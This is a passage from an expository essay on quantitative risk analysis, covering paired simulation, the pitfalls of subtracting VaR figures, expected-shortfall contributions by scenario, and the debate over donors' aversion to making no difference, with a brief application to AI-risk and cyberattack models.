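If the curves come from simulation, the analyst should use the same random draws for both. Suppose the analyst instead runs two separate 10,000-year simulations, one without the measure and one with D half as frequent. The first contains about 20 Ds and the second about 10, but both counts vary by chance. The estimated saving averages 1.0 a year, with a standard deviation of about 0.55. In roughly 4% of such pairs, the run with the measure contains at least as many Ds as the run without it, so the measure seems to do nothing or to cause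 harm.

The analyst can fix this by simulating the years once, then tossing a coin for each D to decide whether the measure prevents it. A, B and C are then the same with and without the measure, so they cancel out. The standard deviation of the saving falls to 0.32, and the estimate can't be negative. Separate runs would need about three times as many years for the same precision.

Pairing matters even more when experts disagree about the frequencies. The five experts' estimates for D range from 0.0002 to 0.0068, which puts the average annual loss between 1.0 and 7.6 without the measure and between 0.9 and 4.2 with it. These ranges overlap so much that a reader who saw nothing else might doubt that the measure helps, even though each expert believes that it halves D. Calculated separately for each expert, the savings are 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 3.4 a year. The decision-maker needs to know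 that, if the measure costs 0.3 a year, it is worthwhile by three experts' estimates and too expensive by two.

It is tempting to subtract one VaR from another and call the result the saving at that confidence level. A case with three equally likely years shows the mistake:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss without the measure | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Loss with the measure | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
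| Saving | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The median loss falls by 50, but the median saving is zero, and the measure doesn't save 50 in any year. This happens because the median losses with and without the measure come from different years. The fall in the mean loss, from 50 to 16.7, does equal the mean saving of 33.3.

The same thing happens in the four-event example. Halving D lowers the 99.9% VaR by 900, from 1,000 to 100, but the 99.9% quantile of the saving is zero because the measure saves money in slightly fewer than 1 in 1,000 years. A report can give either figure if it labels it clearly. It can correctly say that "the 1-in-1,000 loss falls by 900", but not that "there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving at least 900", because that chance is slightly lower.

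### Where the tail comes from

Before choosing a safety measure, a decision-maker may want to know which scenarios cause the tail losses. A scenario's contribution to ES is usually measured as the average loss it causes across the worst 1% of years. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) defines a contribution as the rate at which total ES changes as one position grows. For example, if D's loss rose by 1%, ES would rise by 2.0, which is 1% of D's contribution of 200. These contributions add up to total ES because doubling every loss doubles ES.

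Lumpy losses need an adjustment, because only some of the years in which B is the largest event fit into the worst 1%. *A tale of two allocations* (2026) uses a proportional rule for such cases, which here counts every year in which B is the largest event at about 15% of its full weight.

| Event | Share of the average annual loss | Contribution to 99% ES | Share of 99% ES | Fall in 99% ES if the event never happened |
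|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| B | 7% | 3 | 1% | 3 |
| C | 18% | 50 | 20% | 45 |
| D | 71% | 200 | 79% | 198 |

The last column is slightly lower than the contributions because removing an event brings milder years into the worst 1%. A contribution therefore estimates the effect of a small change well but slightly overestimates the effect of removing a whole scenario.

*A tale of two allocations* compares ES contributions with the average share of the loss that each component causes in a tail year. The two are equal only if the mix of causes stays the same throughout the tail. In the example, D causes only 20% of the bad years but accounts for 79% of ES. Someone planning emergency exercises might care more about which disaster is most likely to cause a bad year, but someone deciding which disaster to prevent should look at the contributions to ES.

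Analysts can also calculate contributions to VaR, but these are harder to estimate than contributions to ES, which *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (2007) calls "quite straightforward" to estimate. With 10,000 simulated years, a contribution to 99% ES is an average over the 100 worst years, whereas a contribution to 99% VaR depends on the few years whose loss is at or very near the VaR. In the example, the loss in all of those few years comes from B, so B accounts for all of the VaR and D for none of it. This is the same error that made removing B look like the best measure.

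Models of AI risk can identify targets in a similar way. Murray and colleagues suggest using them to find bottlenecks, such as a single AI capability that opens up one or more entire routes to harm. But expected damage in their cyber models is the product of four quantities, so halving any one of them halves the expected damage. Choosing which to work on depends on what each reduction would cost and how many kinds of attack it would affect, which can't be determined from the average alone.

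An exceedance curve can distinguish between measures that reduce the number of attacks and measures that reduce the damage from each one. In the earlier example of 20 successful attacks a year, one in a thousand costs $4 billion and the rest cost $1 million each. Halving the number of attacks reduces the chance of a $4 billion attack from 2% a year to 1%. Halving the damage from each attack leaves the chance of a large attack at 2% a year but reduces its damage to $2 billion. Both measures cut the expected annual damage from $100 million to $50 million. A defence that stopped only the small attacks would reduce the expected annual damage by $20 million and leave the chance of a large attack unchanged.

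### Prevention that usually prevents nothing

Halving D's frequency lowers the chance of at least one D in thirty years from 5.8% to 3.0%. The measure has a 97% chance of preventing nothing in that time, because most thirty-year periods would have had no D anyway. After thirty years without a D, nobody could tell whether the measure was the reason.

The chance that one donor's contribution will prevent extinction is far smaller. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Hilary Greaves called it "minuscule". Some donors conclude that they should give to something more certain, and describe their reason as risk aversion.

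Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that this confuses two kinds of risk aversion. People who are averse to risk in how well the world goes dislike very bad outcomes, which often gives them more reason to prevent catastrophes. People who are averse to risk in the difference they themselves make dislike spending money to no effect. In one example, Evie can spend $1,000 on reducing extinction risk, with perhaps one chance in a trillion trillion of preventing extinction, or on a health charity that will probably do a modest amount of good. Only the second kind of risk aversion clearly favours the health charity.

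They object that this second kind can lead people to choose a worse world. A coin toss decides how good the world will be, on a scale where higher is better. The donor can choose A or B. I.e. these are the outcomes, with one number filled in that the paper leaves as a variable:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| The world if the donor does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| The world with A | 20 | 10 |
| The world with B | 10 | 25 |
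| Difference made by A | 10 | 10 |
| Difference made by B | 0 | 25 |

With A, the world ends up at 10 or 20, with equal chances. With B, it ends up at 10 or 25, also with equal chances. B is therefore at least as likely as A to reach any given level of goodness, and more likely to reach levels above 20 and up to 25. Economists call this stochastic dominance, and comparing the two exceedance curves shows it. But a donor who hates making no difference may still choose A. If the donor scores each result by the square root of the difference made, A scores 3.2 and B averages 2.5.

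In another example, two donors, Rio and Renzo, can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that if both donors choose them, exactly one succeeds and saves four lives. Two safe projects also save four lives, but they do some harm. If both donors are averse to making no difference, and the harm is small enough, both choose the safe project, and the result is certain to be worse than if both had chosen the risky one.

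These examples don't show that every cautious donor is making such a mistake. A certain benefit of 0.9 a year is worth less on average than halving D, but halving D doesn't stochastically dominate it, because the world is slightly better with the certain benefit in nearly every year. Greaves and colleagues conclude only that such preferences aren't purely benevolent, and leave open whether people may have other good reasons for them, such as wanting a more meaningful life. A defender could add that donors know much more about their own effects than about the state of the whole world, so focusing on those effects may be a reasonable rule of thumb.

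The Rio and Renzo case suggests a practical way to reduce the conflict by looking at many projects together. If a fund supports 100 independent measures that each have a 3% chance of preventing a disaster, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them does, so the fund as a whole doesn't look like a long shot even though each grant does. But this approach can't help much with extinction, because all the grants concern the same event, and even all the donors together may change its probability by only a fraction of a percentage point.

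### What counts as a difference

Rethink Priorities modelled several attitudes to risk and found that the results depended heavily on whether a project makes a difference by lowering the probability of a catastrophe, or only by preventing one that would otherwise have happened. Under the stricter definition, even slight aversion to making no difference made the riskier existential-risk projects look worse than doing nothing, because they could also backfire. The safer projects still looked better than doing nothing under slight aversion, but not under moderate aversion.

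The report describes the degree of aversion using a choice between saving 10 people for certain and possibly saving 1,000. Someone who maximises expected lives saved would take the gamble at any chance above 1%. Someone who requires at least a 3% chance would, in one of the models, reject every existential-risk project that Rethink Priorities considered. The same person would value a 3% chance of preventing a D, worth $1,000 billion, no more than a certain saving of $10 billion, which is a third of the gamble's expected value. The discount grows as the chance shrinks. If the attitude follows a simple power formula, this person would give a one-in-a-million chance the weight of about one in 76 million.

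If lowering the probability counts as a benefit, the results are much less severe and depend on whether a project changes the probability, and in which direction. In these models, projects with a high chance of having an effect and a low chance of backfiring remained cost-effective. The cost-effectiveness of riskier projects fell sharply, and at higher levels of aversion they became worse than doing nothing. The earlier distinction between uncertainty about an average and variability in outcomes applies here to a grant instead of a loss.

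People can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about a grant, as *How Rethink Priorities is Addressing Risk and Uncertainty* points out. A report can serve all of them if it keeps the quantities separate. For example, an invented grant has a 50% chance of lowering D's annual frequency from 0.002 to 0.001, a 40% chance of leaving it unchanged and a 10% chance of raising it to 0.003.

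| What the reader cares about | What to report | Result for this grant |
|---|---|---|
| How the world goes | Chance of at least one D in 30 years, without and with the grant | 5.8% and 4.7% |
| Whether the grant changes the risk | Chance that it lowers, doesn't change or raises D's frequency | 50%, 40% and 10% |
| Whether the grant changes what happens | Chance that it prevents at least one D in 30 years, or causes at least one | 1.5% and 0.3% |

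All three rows can come from one paired simulation, so reporting them all takes little extra work. Greaves and colleagues would want the decision to rest on the first row, extended to a full curve. That seems right for a public body, whose citizens live with the outcome and gain nothing from knowing which agency was responsible for it. The second row is useful even to someone who ignores the dispute, because it shows what a pilot study could be worth. If a study could identify the harmful case in advance and stop the grant, the expected saving would rise from 0.4 to 0.5 a year. The third row is mainly useful for setting the funder's expectations, since there is a 98% chance of seeing no effect in thirty years even if the grant was a good decision.
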